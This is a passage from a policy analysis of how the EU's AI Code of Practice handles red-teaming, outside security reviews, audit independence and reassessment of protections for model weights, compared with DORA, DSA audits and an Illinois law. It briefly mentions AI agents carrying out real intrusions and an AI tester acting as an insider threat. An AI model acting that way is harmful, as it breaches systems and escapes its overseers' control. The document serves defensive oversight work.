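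Leg-ups should also have limits. Under the ECB framework, the control team should not hand over the flag or switch off security controls, and it must log the help it gives. The log should also include the reason for the help. If testers needed an account after two months of failed attempts, the test has shown that the outer defences are fairly good, but it has shown very little about them if the testers had run out of time. Without the log, a reader who learns that the red team reached the weights can't tell how worrying that is.

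### The EU's testing rules for financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, turns these ideas into binding rules. Its chapter *Digital operational resilience testing* has two tiers. Under the first, all but the smallest firms must run appropriate tests, such as vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests, at least once a year on every system that supports a critical or important function.

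The most important firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, which is security red-teaming despite its name. FMA's *DORA*, a page by Austria's financial regulator, quotes the legal definition, a "controlled, bespoke, intelligence-led (red team) test" of a firm's critical live systems. The duty applies to systemically important banks and, for example, payment companies that handled more than EUR 150 billion in each of the previous two years, but the authorities can exempt a firm if the test isn't justified.

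The Act and the European Commission's regulation contain the binding requirements. TIBER-EU, the ECB's framework, is a non-binding manual for carrying them out. The Code leaves almost all of the same points open:

| | Financial firms | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At least every three years, though the authority can change this | "Frequent", as appropriate |
| Length | At least 12 weeks of active testing | No minimum |
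| External testers | A manager with five years' experience and at least two testers with two years each; five earlier assignments between them; insurance | No qualifications |
| Use of the firm's own staff as testers | Forbidden for significant banks; others must hire external testers for every third test | No restriction |
| Systems | Live systems behind critical functions, within a scope that the authority approves | Network and physical access controls; no mention of live systems |
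| Scenarios | At least three, based on research by an outside threat intelligence provider | None specified, though the evidence must relate to the Security Goal |
| Secrecy | The defenders must not know | No mention |
| Authority's part | Takes part in every phase and issues an attestation | No part in the test |
| Repairs | A plan that covers the root cause of each finding | No mention |

In exceptional circumstances, a firm can hire testers who don't meet the requirements if it addresses the extra risk and records how. The authority can object before the firm signs the contract.

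The attestation confirms only that the firm carried out the test according to the rules. It has to include the dates, the functions in scope, the number of days of active testing, whether the firm used its own testers, and the documents the authority examined. It doesn't have to state whether the testers reached their flags. The ECB explains that the test does not end in a "pass or fail", because its purpose is for the firm to learn.

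A bank can therefore receive the attestation even if the testers capture every flag. However strong its defences, it may not receive one if its security team hears about the test in advance, because the ECB guide allows the test manager to treat a breach of secrecy as a failure to meet the conditions. This design is sensible because a bank that needed a good result to get the attestation would have a strong reason to hire weak testers and give them a narrow scope.

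The smallest external team, three people working full time for 12 weeks, would put in about 8.3 person-months. As a rough estimate using the invented numbers from the earlier calculation, a clean result from such a test without any leg-ups would lower the probability of weak defences from 50% to 31%. If the testers started inside and this saved three quarters of the work, a clean result would lower it to 4%. Starting inside makes a bigger difference than the extra length, so the Code's lack of a rule on starting access may be a more serious gap than its lack of a rule on duration.

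Parts of the regime would not suit AI companies. The ECB gives resources and cost as the reason for the three-year interval, but a leading AI company may replace its models and much of its infrastructure several times in that period. The Code calls for "frequent" testing, which clearly means more often than every three years. Live testing also risks system crashes and the loss or disclosure of data, according to the ECB, and at an AI company a careless tester could ruin an expensive training run. But a separate copy of the systems would lack the real staff, accounts and bad habits that an attacker exploits, so a provider should probably accept some risk and limit what the testers may touch.

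A provider can use the method without waiting for new rules. The ECB states that the framework is open to firms of any type and size, including those outside finance. An AI company could adopt the 12-week minimum, the tester qualifications and the secrecy rules now. It couldn't obtain the attestation, because no authority performs that role for AI companies under the Code. A provider that followed the rest would still have a much stronger case that its red-teaming was "appropriate" than one that designed its own exercise.

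### AI-assisted attacks and testing

All of these figures assume that testers and attackers get the same amount done in a month. AI makes this assumption much less reliable. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents showed that AI can now carry out real intrusions, not only help people with single steps.

Suppose, again with an invented figure, that AI tools make each attacker ten times as productive. The attacker's 40 person-months are now equivalent to 400, and the chance of success against the strong defences in the earlier example rises from 8% to 55%. Defences that were adequate last year may therefore be inadequate now, even if the company has changed nothing.

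Testers can use the same tools. If they also become ten times as productive, their 3 person-months count as 30, and one clean test lowers the probability of weak defences to 5%. But the attacker's overall chance of success is still 57%, because even the strong defences are no longer strong enough. Better testing only helps if the provider also raises its standard for what counts as secure. To get back to an 8% risk, the provider would need defences ten times as hard to break.

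A red team without AI tools still does 3 person-months of work, while the attacker does 400. If the team finds no vulnerabilities, that is almost no evidence that the system would withstand this attacker, so a provider should ask which models the testers used before relying on the result.

The difference between a scan and a penetration test is also becoming less clear. A conventional scanner looks for flaws on a list, whereas an AI model can read source code, find a flaw that isn't on any list and test whether it can be exploited. A clean conventional scan is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, because attackers can use AI models to look for the flaws it misses at little cost.

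The Code partly anticipated this, since its list of systemic risks includes "automated vulnerability discovery" and the automatic creation of attacks. But the assurance clause does not mention AI-assisted testing. The closest provision is in Appendix 4.3, which covers software interfaces that can reach unreleased weights. In Zacherl's copy, a provider can have these interfaces reviewed by a security team, by automated tools, or by both. Any automated review must be at least as good as the best one the provider uses for other sensitive code. If a company has its strongest model check its payment software, for example, it can't use a weaker tool to check the interface to its weights.

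The same reasoning should apply to red-teaming. A company that has built a model with strong hacking skills would struggle to argue that testing without it is state of the art. It also has a practical reason to attack its own systems with the model before release, while most criminals lack such a tool. After release, some criminals will find ways to use the model.

An AI tester with access to the internal network is itself a possible insider threat under the Code, so the provider should confine it to agreed systems, record everything it does and keep a person ready to stop it. A dummy file is even more useful with an AI tester than with human testers.

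AI also makes a clean test result go out of date sooner. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because models, software and user behaviour keep changing. They want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on and to withdraw the finding automatically when a key condition no longer holds. For a security test, one of those conditions should be the strength of the AI tools available to attackers. If a red team fails to break in with the best models available in March, a team with September's models might still succeed, even if the company's systems haven't changed.

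## When an outside review is required and what makes it independent

A provider's own staff could carry out every test described so far except bug bounties. Only one item in Appendix 4.5 of the Code, the outside security review, calls for independent outsiders, and its objective includes the condition "if internal expertise is inadequate".

### Two readings of the condition

On a narrow reading, a provider owes an outside review only if its own experts are not good enough. That condition is part of the objective, and a method exists only to achieve its objective. The objective doesn't apply to a provider whose experts are good enough, so on this reading it can skip the review without replacing it or explaining why.

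On a broad reading, regular outside reviews are the default for all Signatories, because Measure 6.2 requires them to implement the methods listed in Appendix 4, which include outside review. A provider with strong experts may use an internal review instead, but it must justify this deviation from a listed method in its Model Report. ASIS International's summary fits this reading, since it lists outside reviews without the condition.

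The narrow reading fits the wording better. None of the other six objectives in Appendix 4.5 contains an "if", and on the broad reading this one would have very little effect. The reporting rules also support the narrow reading. In the copy of the chapter titled *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), Measure 7.4 requires a Signatory to justify the omission if it used no outside evaluator to test its model. It also requires any available reports from outside security reviewers, but a Signatory that has none doesn't have to explain why.

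Under both readings, a provider with adequate experts can do without outsiders. In practice, the readings differ mainly in whether the AI Office receives the provider's reasons automatically or has to ask for them. Measure 10.1, in Zacherl's text, requires Signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk management so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. Deciding that no outsider needs to examine the company's security is surely a key decision, so a prudent provider will write down its reasoning under either reading.

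Neither reading makes clear what "internal expertise" means. Since the objective is validation, the relevant skill is testing defences rather than building them. A company might employ excellent security engineers who have never led an attack on a network. The expertise required also depends on the Security Goal. A team that can imitate a group of ten criminals may be unable to imitate an intelligence service, so a provider whose Goal covers attacks by states needs better testers.

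Outside reviewers are also useful when a provider has enough expertise in-house. An in-house team tends to share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the system, and may not want to embarrass them. Brundage and colleagues point out that penetration testing can reveal critical flaws that even highly qualified in-house teams have missed. Yet the Code excuses a provider from an outside review if its in-house team is highly qualified.

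### Is the condition circular?

The condition invites an obvious objection, which goes like this:

1. A provider owes an outside review only if its own expertise is inadequate.
2. The provider decides whether its expertise is adequate.
3. It takes security expertise to judge security expertise, so an inadequate team is likely to misjudge itself.
4. A provider that admits its team is inadequate has to pay for a review, show its secrets to strangers and perhaps receive an embarrassing report, so it has a motive to be generous to itself.
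5. Therefore, the providers that most need an outside review are the least likely to get one.

The argument assumes the narrow reading, because under the broad reading every provider without an outside review would at least have to explain why it didn't have one. The argument is correct that the provider makes the initial decision, but the AI Office can disagree later.

The claim that weak teams misjudge themselves is only partly true. A company with two security staff knows that it can't imitate ten professionals, and a team that first heard about a break-in from a journalist has fairly clear evidence of its own weakness. The claim is most convincing for a competent team that has never faced a very good attacker, because it has had no experience that would show what it is missing.

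Cost is unlikely to do much to deter the largest companies from outside reviews. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lightest kind of audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. The risks of embarrassment and leaks are probably bigger deterrents.

One reply is that the security team need not judge itself. Measure 8.1 requires each Signatory to make someone responsible for "systemic risk assurance", which means telling the board or a similar body whether the company's risk management is adequate. Under the Code, a provider is presumed to have met this part of the measure if it gives the job to someone suitable, such as a head of internal audit, supported by an audit team and, as appropriate, outside help. That person could decide whether the company's testers are good enough.

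This addresses much of the worry about self-assessment, provided the internal auditors understand security or hire someone who does. But the auditors still have a motive to be generous, because they and the testers have the same employer. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance. Smaller companies don't even need an audit team, because their boards can carry out the assessment themselves.

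Another reply relies on the Code's rule that Signatories interpret every measure in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. Under that rule, a provider that is unsure whether its expertise is adequate should assume it isn't, because wasting some money on an unnecessary review is better than skipping a necessary one and risking the theft of its model weights. This is good advice for a provider acting in good faith, but the condition still applies because the drafters wrote it into the text.

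Finally, the AI Office can check the provider's judgement. It receives the Model Report, normally without redactions, in which the provider must explain how its security mitigations meet the Security Goal. It can also ask for the records behind the decision, and the Commission can appoint its own experts. This is the most important of the three checks because it is the only one from outside the company. But it may come long after the decision, and it depends on officials noticing that there was no review, when the provider doesn't have to say in the Model Report whether there was one.

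The condition is therefore less circular than it looks, but a provider could overrate its team for a long time before anyone noticed. An outside review that finds nothing the provider's staff had missed is the best evidence that the provider doesn't need outside reviewers. A provider could reasonably commission an outside review at the start and use the result to decide how often to repeat it.

### What "independent external" means

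Under the Code's glossary, an independent external person or body must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the Signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. It must also be free from the Signatory's control in reaching its conclusions, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". The Code uses "including" to introduce minimum requirements, so even an honest reviewer without these safeguards and policies does not meet the definition.

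Suppose a security consultancy has reviewed the same provider every year for five years and hopes to win the next contract. Whether it is financially dependent on the provider turns on how much losing this client would hurt it. Charging a fee can't be enough by itself, or no provider could ever pay for a review. In other fields, one client can typically account for no more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, according to Brundage and colleagues, who suggest that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few companies to audit. At 15%, a firm that charges $1 million for a review needs annual fees of at least about $6.7 million. A large consultancy would easily meet that requirement, but a small specialist might not, even if it knows far more about protecting model weights.

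The consultancy may also have helped to design the systems it is reviewing. The definition doesn't expressly forbid this, though a suitable conflict-of-interest policy would. The usual cautionary example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm could end up auditing work it had helped to design. The consultancy should count as independent if the provider accounts for a small share of its income, its fee doesn't depend on its findings and it didn't build what it is checking.

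The provider's cloud host, whose data centres store the weights, is a harder case. The definition concerns whether the reviewer depends on the provider. A very large host could lose this customer with little effect on its business, so on a literal reading it might pass the first test, even though the provider can't operate without it.

The host would still be reviewing its own locks, guards and servers, and a report of serious flaws could drive away its other customers. If it also owned a large stake in the provider, it would have more reason to be lenient. Only the wording on conflict-of-interest policies addresses this problem. A sensible reading is that the host can't review anything it runs itself. Its test reports are still useful evidence, but they are not an independent review.

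A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute qualifies as independent most easily, since it doesn't depend on the provider's fees and the provider doesn't control it. But it may still want to stay on good terms with the provider. Brundage and colleagues warn that outside assessors who need a developer's cooperation to see its future models may feel pressure to soften their findings, and this applies to a public institute as long as testing is voluntary.

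A security review also produces a detailed list of a company's weaknesses. A provider whose Security Goal includes protection against hostile states may understandably hesitate to give that list to any government, particularly a foreign one. The institute might therefore be the wrong reviewer for the most sensitive systems, even though this doesn't make it less independent.

### Stricter rules for model evaluators

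The definition of independence doesn't cover competence, so someone with no ties to the provider and no security expertise could satisfy it. Appendix 3.5 of the Code covers competence for outside model evaluators, but the Code has no equivalent for security reviewers.

| | Outside model evaluators | Outside security reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| When the provider needs them | Always, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model, or a proper search finds nobody qualified | If internal expertise is inadequate |
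| What counts as a proper search | Starting early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it identifies | No rule |
| If the search fails | The provider allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk | No rule |
| Qualifications | Expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience, good information security, and a promise of confidentiality where needed | None |
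| Access and resources | Adequate access, information, time and other resources | None specified |
| Interference | The provider may not store or analyse the test data without permission | No rule |
| Explanation in the Model Report | Why the provider used nobody, or why it chose this evaluator | None |

By default, an AI company has to bring in outsiders to evaluate its models, but it can rely on its own staff to validate its security. Internal expertise, however strong, isn't one of the exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators.

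Signatories also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who study a released model and follow certain rules, and signatories normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Security reviewers get no such promise. A longer delay in publishing security findings would often be justified, since rebuilding a key system can take months, but a reviewer with no right to publish has much less leverage over a provider that ignores its findings.

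The drafting debate may partly explain the difference. interface's *Position Statement* describes compulsory outside assessment before release as arguably the most contentious measure in the process. This assessment would combine a review of risk management with tests that try to get harmful output from a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. While the debate centred on models, the outside security review became conditional in the final draft.

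The drafters may also have assumed that security testing could regulate itself because it is a much older profession. Brundage and colleagues agree that ordinary penetration testing and security certification are mature, but they find outside assessment of AI-specific protections, including those for model weights, far less developed. A provider can close most of the gap by voluntarily applying the Appendix 3.5 rules to its security reviewers. The contract should also let the AI Office see the full report, because Measure 7.4 requires such reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow.

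### Four levels of assurance

Even an independent and skilled reviewer may see very little. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Typical length | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | Deception it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through a software interface, and a few internal documents | Heavy | Any deliberate concealment |
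| 2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of how systems work inside, plus logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Findings rest mainly on direct evidence, but auditors assume nobody is actively deceiving them | Long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | A full view of all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Auditors check every important claim directly | Very sophisticated schemes, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
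| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Auditors allow for a company determined to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they judged level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, and very tentatively expected level 3 to become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimated that level 2 would cost $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year.

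The scheme is easier to understand when applied to a single claim. Appendix 4.2 of the Code calls for a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. Suppose a provider claims that its register is complete:

- At level 1, the auditor reads the register and asks the person who keeps it whether anything is missing.
- At level 2, the auditor picks a sample of servers and access logs and compares them with the register. This could well turn up a copy that an engineer made for an experiment and forgot, but not one that somebody had hidden outside the sample.
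- At level 3, the auditor can search any system and watches for new copies over several years.
- At level 4, tamper-evident records and surprise visits to data centres could expose a copy that senior managers had hidden on purpose.

Forgotten copies are probably much more common than hidden ones, so moving from level 1 to level 2 may bring most of the benefit, at a price any leading AI company can afford.

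A typical security review lasts a few weeks. The reviewers work within an agreed scope, read the documents they receive, interview some staff and perhaps carry out a penetration test. This provides level 1 evidence about the whole company. The fit is imperfect because access to models largely defines the levels, and a security reviewer may never work with a model. Testers who break into a server also observe its weakness directly, so their evidence about that server is as direct as anything at level 2.

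But the provider usually chose the server. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one part of a company as if it described the whole. One of their examples is a company whose public interface is well defended but whose stored weights and training systems are comparatively exposed. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. To reach level 2, the reviewers would need months instead of weeks, the freedom to choose what they sample, records of past incidents, and proof that the company really uses the systems they examined.

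### What the Digital Services Act audits found

Brundage and colleagues also worry about who pays the auditor. Even if an auditor's fee doesn't depend on its findings, it may expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence about how well they work.

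The EU has already tried the usual arrangement, in which the audited company pays, on a large scale under its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Many people distrusted the platforms' reports about themselves, and *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) links those doubts to years of calls for a way to verify the platforms' data. The Act requires very large platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*). It bans fees that depend on the result, and the rules also limit the other services an auditor may sell to the platform (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024).

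For each duty, the auditor gives one of three opinions, which *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes from the Act: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the detailed audit rules reproduced by Eurlexa, a positive opinion means the auditor has concluded with "a reasonable level of assurance" that the platform complied. A positive opinion with comments has the same conclusion, but the auditor may add remarks on the benchmarks it applied or recommend minor improvements.

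Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that 19 platforms and search engines were audited in 2024, and that every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In the 2025 round, 19 received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat received a fully positive one.

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* raised the concern that a firm like PwC or EY might hesitate to publish a negative report on Meta or Google if it also audited their accounts. KPMG, Deloitte and EY went on to carry out nearly all the first audits, and many of them already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. EY's audits of Facebook and Google's search engine both included negative conclusions,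 so being paid by the client did not stop EY from finding fault.

However, the faults they found mostly concerned rules that are easy to check. The rule with the most negative opinions, in 43% of the reports that KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* compared, requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about a complaint and how to challenge it. By contrast, DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that first-round opinions on the Act's broadest duties, which are to assess and reduce systemic risks, were mostly positive, with or without comments, and negative only for X.

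The auditors gave no opinion on these duties for four providers because the Commission was already investigating them. This made the audits least informative where the regulator had the most doubts. The auditors mainly checked whether the platforms had a documented process and whether their paperwork linked each risk to some response. Most platforms may have handled these risks well, but these checks couldn't establish that.

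The audit rules also have the platform supply the benchmarks that the auditor applies, which makes a good result easier to get when a duty is vague. Outsiders can't easily judge the auditors' work either. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined whether the methods described in the first round of audit reports could plausibly assess how the platforms' algorithms behave. The researchers had only the public versions of the reports and couldn't confirm that the auditors had done what they described. The researchers also doubted that interviews would be feasible, because the auditors had signed non-disclosure agreements.

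In *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*, Bertuzzi (2024) quoted a Commission official who was more positive, considering the first round largely a success and noting that many companies were already correcting themselves. Those corrections are a real benefit, and the Commission can see more than academics can. But the Commission did not rely on the audits alone. KPMG, one of the main auditors, counted 58 formal requests for information and 15 investigations.

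There is little evidence so far that a platform can get a positive audit result by switching firms. X switched from FTI Consulting to BDO after its first audit, according to BDO's *2025 X DSA Audit Report* (2025), but still didn't get a positive result.

The duty to secure AI models is much closer to the vague duties in the Digital Services Act than to the precise ones, because the "adequate" standard is open-ended and the provider writes its own Security Goal, as a platform supplies its own benchmarks. If the EU only made security audits compulsory, auditors would probably find late background checks and missing records long before they found that ten professionals could copy the model's weights. They would have to attack the systems, as well as read about them, to discover that.

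### Audit duties in US states

Three American states have passed frontier AI safety laws, but only Illinois requires outside audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the California and New York laws do not. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

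The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its yearly audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. It covers several points that the EU's Code leaves open. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists detailed requirements for auditors' competence, screening out conflicts of interest and publishing the reports. The audit duty also applies to every large developer, however good its own experts are.

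The audits will probably cover security to some extent. Lawmakers based the Illinois law largely on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and Brundage and colleagues found that both of those fully include information security. But the auditors will check whether each company complied with its own published framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The audit will therefore be easier to pass for a company that promises little about protecting its weights than for one that promises to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

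## How often security must be reassessed and reported

Retesting a control, reassessing risk and updating a report are separate jobs, and doing one doesn't replace the others. A company can produce an up-to-date report based on very old tests. If a company replaces the system that holds the encryption keys for its model weights, testers retest the control by trying to steal the new keys. Managers then reassess the risk by deciding whether the danger of theft is still low enough. Someone also has to update the company's report to the AI Office to describe the new system.

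The Code sets clear timing for reassessing risk and updating documents, but almost none for retesting. The only control in Appendix 4 with a fixed interval is the six-monthly check on who and what may access the weights.

| Duty | Latest date | What brings it forward | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full risk assessment (Measure 1.2) | Before the model goes on the market | Anything that requires a new Model Report | The results, in the Model Report |
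| Framework assessment (Measure 1.3) | Every 12 months after the model goes on the market | Reasonable grounds to think that the Framework, or the company's adherence to it, is or will become materially weaker | Any updated Framework, within five business days of its approval |
| Model Report update (Measures 7.6 and 7.7) | Every six months for the most capable models | Reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk is materially weaker | The update, within five business days of its approval |
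| Report of a serious cybersecurity breach (Measure 9.3) | Five days after the company learns that its model was involved | Not applicable | A first report, then updates and a final report |
| Red-teaming, outside reviews and integrity tests (Appendix 4.5) | No date, only "frequent", "regular" and "periodic" | Nothing specific | Reports of independent outside reviews |

### Continuous assessment

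The Commission's guidelines on the Act require providers to assess systemic risk "continuously" throughout a model's life. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the passage in its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, so the duty starts well before release. Providers may combine ongoing checks with deeper assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

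Under Measure 1.2, providers carry out ongoing checks using monitoring after release, information about serious incidents, and quick model evaluations at "trigger points" they choose. METR's template suggests running an evaluation each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, after each later stage of training, and before more teams get access or the model gets new tools.

All of these evaluations examine the model. Giving another team access also creates more accounts that a thief could steal, but the template calls for evaluating the model again and determining which mitigations its capabilities require. Nobody has to test whether the existing mitigations still work. Only a recital mentions "the importance of continuously assessing their effectiveness".

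The full assessment is more demanding because the provider must decide whether the risk is acceptable with its current security. But Samwald and colleagues let providers reuse parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". A provider can therefore rely on an old security test if it can explain why the result still holds.

### The yearly Framework assessment

The Framework describes how the whole company manages systemic risk. For security, it outlines which mitigations the company would need as its models reach each risk tier, a level of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. The company must approve the Framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model belongs to the systemic-risk class.

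The yearly assessment covers whether the Framework suits the company's models, now and over the next 12 months, and whether the company has followed it. For example, if a company commits in its Framework to a red-team exercise every quarter but runs only two in a year, the assessment must record the two missed exercises and the reasons. If this could happen again, the company also needs a plan to prevent it.

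A company can thus set its own testing schedule, since the Code doesn't set one. But it has a reason not to, because a schedule would create deadlines it could miss. The AI Office automatically receives the Framework and its updates but not the assessment, so it may learn about the missing exercises only if it asks.

A provider must sometimes reassess security before a year has passed. Grounds for an earlier assessment include serious incidents, near misses (events that could have become serious incidents) and security mitigations that are "likely to become materially less effective". The last ground covers expected changes, so a company that expects criminals to get much better hacking tools in the spring should reassess before then.

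### When the Model Report needs an update

The Model Report contains the provider's case for accepting the risks of a particular model. The provider must update it within "a reasonable amount of time" when there are reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined that case, such as a new capability, a serious incident or a near miss. But if the provider deliberately changes a model, it must finish both the full risk assessment and the update before releasing the changed version.

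A provider's most capable models on the market also need an update at least every six months, with three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to things such as tools have not changed since the last report.
- The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model for every systemic risk.

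These exceptions depend mostly on the model and little on the provider's defences. A provider could move its weights to a new data centre, replace its login system and lose half its security team, and still skip the six-monthly update because the model had not changed. It would have to make an update only if those changes materially weakened its case for accepting the risk, and the provider is the first to judge whether they did.

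### What the Model Report contains about security

Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe:

- its Security Goal;
- all the security mitigations it has implemented;
- how they meet the Goal, including how far they align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's;
- why each substitute for a method listed in Appendix 4 achieves the same objective.

The provider must also outline any new or materially updated mitigations it intends to introduce for the models it plans to develop.

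The Code requires much more detail about model evaluations than about security, for which providers need not report test results, dates or limitations. For model evaluations, the provider must supply all results that help explain the model's risks, say how it ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the limitations of its safety mitigations.

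A provider could try to explain "how the mitigations meet the Security Goal" by describing its encryption and access rules in detail without mentioning any tests. That explanation would be hard to make convincing, because the reader would have to assume that the measures work. The AI Office would learn more from a short entry for each test that gives its date, scope and result, and the access the testers started with. Listing every unrepaired flaw would create a security risk, because a thief could use the list, so the provider could instead let officials read those details on its premises.

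The AI Office may also receive the security description late. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim version of the report first and deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release. The interim version must cover the reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the security description and the outside reviews.

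### Which outside reviews the provider must attach

The provider must include any available report from a security review by "an independent external party pursuant to Appendix 4.5". The duty therefore covers security reviews as well as outside evaluations of the model, although the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions only the evaluations when it describes Measure 7.4.

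The rule refers to the whole of Appendix 4.5, which includes red-teaming, so it probably also covers reports on red-team exercises by independent firms. It doesn't cover reports by the provider's own testers or by outside firms that aren't independent. A review that a provider commissioned only to satisfy a customer may not be "pursuant to" the appendix, but a provider that cites it as evidence of good security should attach it.

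Existing confidentiality obligations can limit what the provider hands over, and the reviewer keeps control of publication. Attaching a review doesn't mean the provider agrees with it.

### What the public sees

Under Measure 10.2, a provider publishes a summary of its Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would make its defences less effective. The Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safety and security mitigations.

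A public summary could therefore state that the provider encrypts its weights and hires outside testers, without revealing whether those testers gained access to the weights. The Code does not require the provider to publish the reviews themselves, and it sets no deadline for the summary. Providers don't need to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

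Removing details of an unfixed flaw is sensible, but providers could voluntarily publish the dates of their last red-team exercise and last outside review. Those dates would give an attacker very little help and would let outsiders see how old the evidence was.

### A worked example from March to October 2027

Suppose a Signatory releases its first model under the Code on Monday 1 March 2027. Its latest red-team exercise ended on 10 May 2026, when the same systems protected an earlier, unreleased model. The testers failed to enter the data centre, get past the login system, or reach the stored weights from an ordinary engineer's laptop.

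The company must approve its Framework by 15 February and complete a full risk assessment before it releases the model on 1 March. The Model Report is due on the day of release, or by 22 March if the AI Office accepts an interim version. The red-team results are almost ten months old at release, but the company can still use them if the systems and the likely attackers have changed little since the test.

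On 10 May, a software supplier discloses a critical flaw that lets attackers bypass the login system. Appendix 4.1 calls for "regular software updates and patch management", so the company has to install the fix, but the Code sets no deadline. The European Commission's action plan urges organisations to patch faster because AI reduces the time attackers need to exploit a flaw.

If the company installs the fix within hours and its logs show no intrusion, its justification for accepting the risk probably still holds, and the Model Report doesn't need to change. If the servers were exposed for three weeks and the logs are incomplete, the company should update the report and assess its Framework early. A flaw that nobody exploited doesn't require a serious incident report. The company should also test the repaired login system, although the Code sets no deadline for that.

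If the company releases a more capable version on 16 August, its duty depends on how it built that version. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, a model that the original provider develops further from the same pre-training run is another version of the same model. In that case, the company must finish a full risk assessment and update its Model Report before the release. If it approves the updated report on Friday 13 August, the AI Office need not receive it until 20 August, four days after the release.

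A new pre-training run would produce a new model, which needs its own Model Report by the day of release. The old model's six-monthly update would be due on 1 September, but the company could skip it even if the new model's release were delayed to 20 September, because a more capable model would still be less than a month away.

In both cases, the company has to review its Security Goal, which must take account of what its models can do. Suppose it adds a foreign intelligence service to its list of attackers, but its earlier red team imitated criminals. That team's failure to reach the model weights is weak evidence that the intelligence service would also fail.

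On 4 October, the security team discovers that an intruder has used an engineer's stolen account to open the file containing the model's weights. Measure 9.3 covers serious cybersecurity breaches that the model's involvement directly or indirectly led to. The rule expressly includes the exfiltration of weights, although its general wording better suits a model that hacks another company than one that a thief copies. Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration as "access or transfer" by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. The company should therefore report the breach even if it can't tell whether the intruder copied the file.

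The first report is due by Saturday 9 October. The weekend counts because this deadline is in days, whereas other deadlines in the Code are in business days. The report covers the dates, harm, chain of events, model's involvement, company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can supply the root cause later. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) records that the Commission has issued a form with matching fields.

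If the company reports on 9 October, it must report again by 6 November, and then at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the risks. The company can therefore treat a theft of model weights as resolved while the thief still has them.

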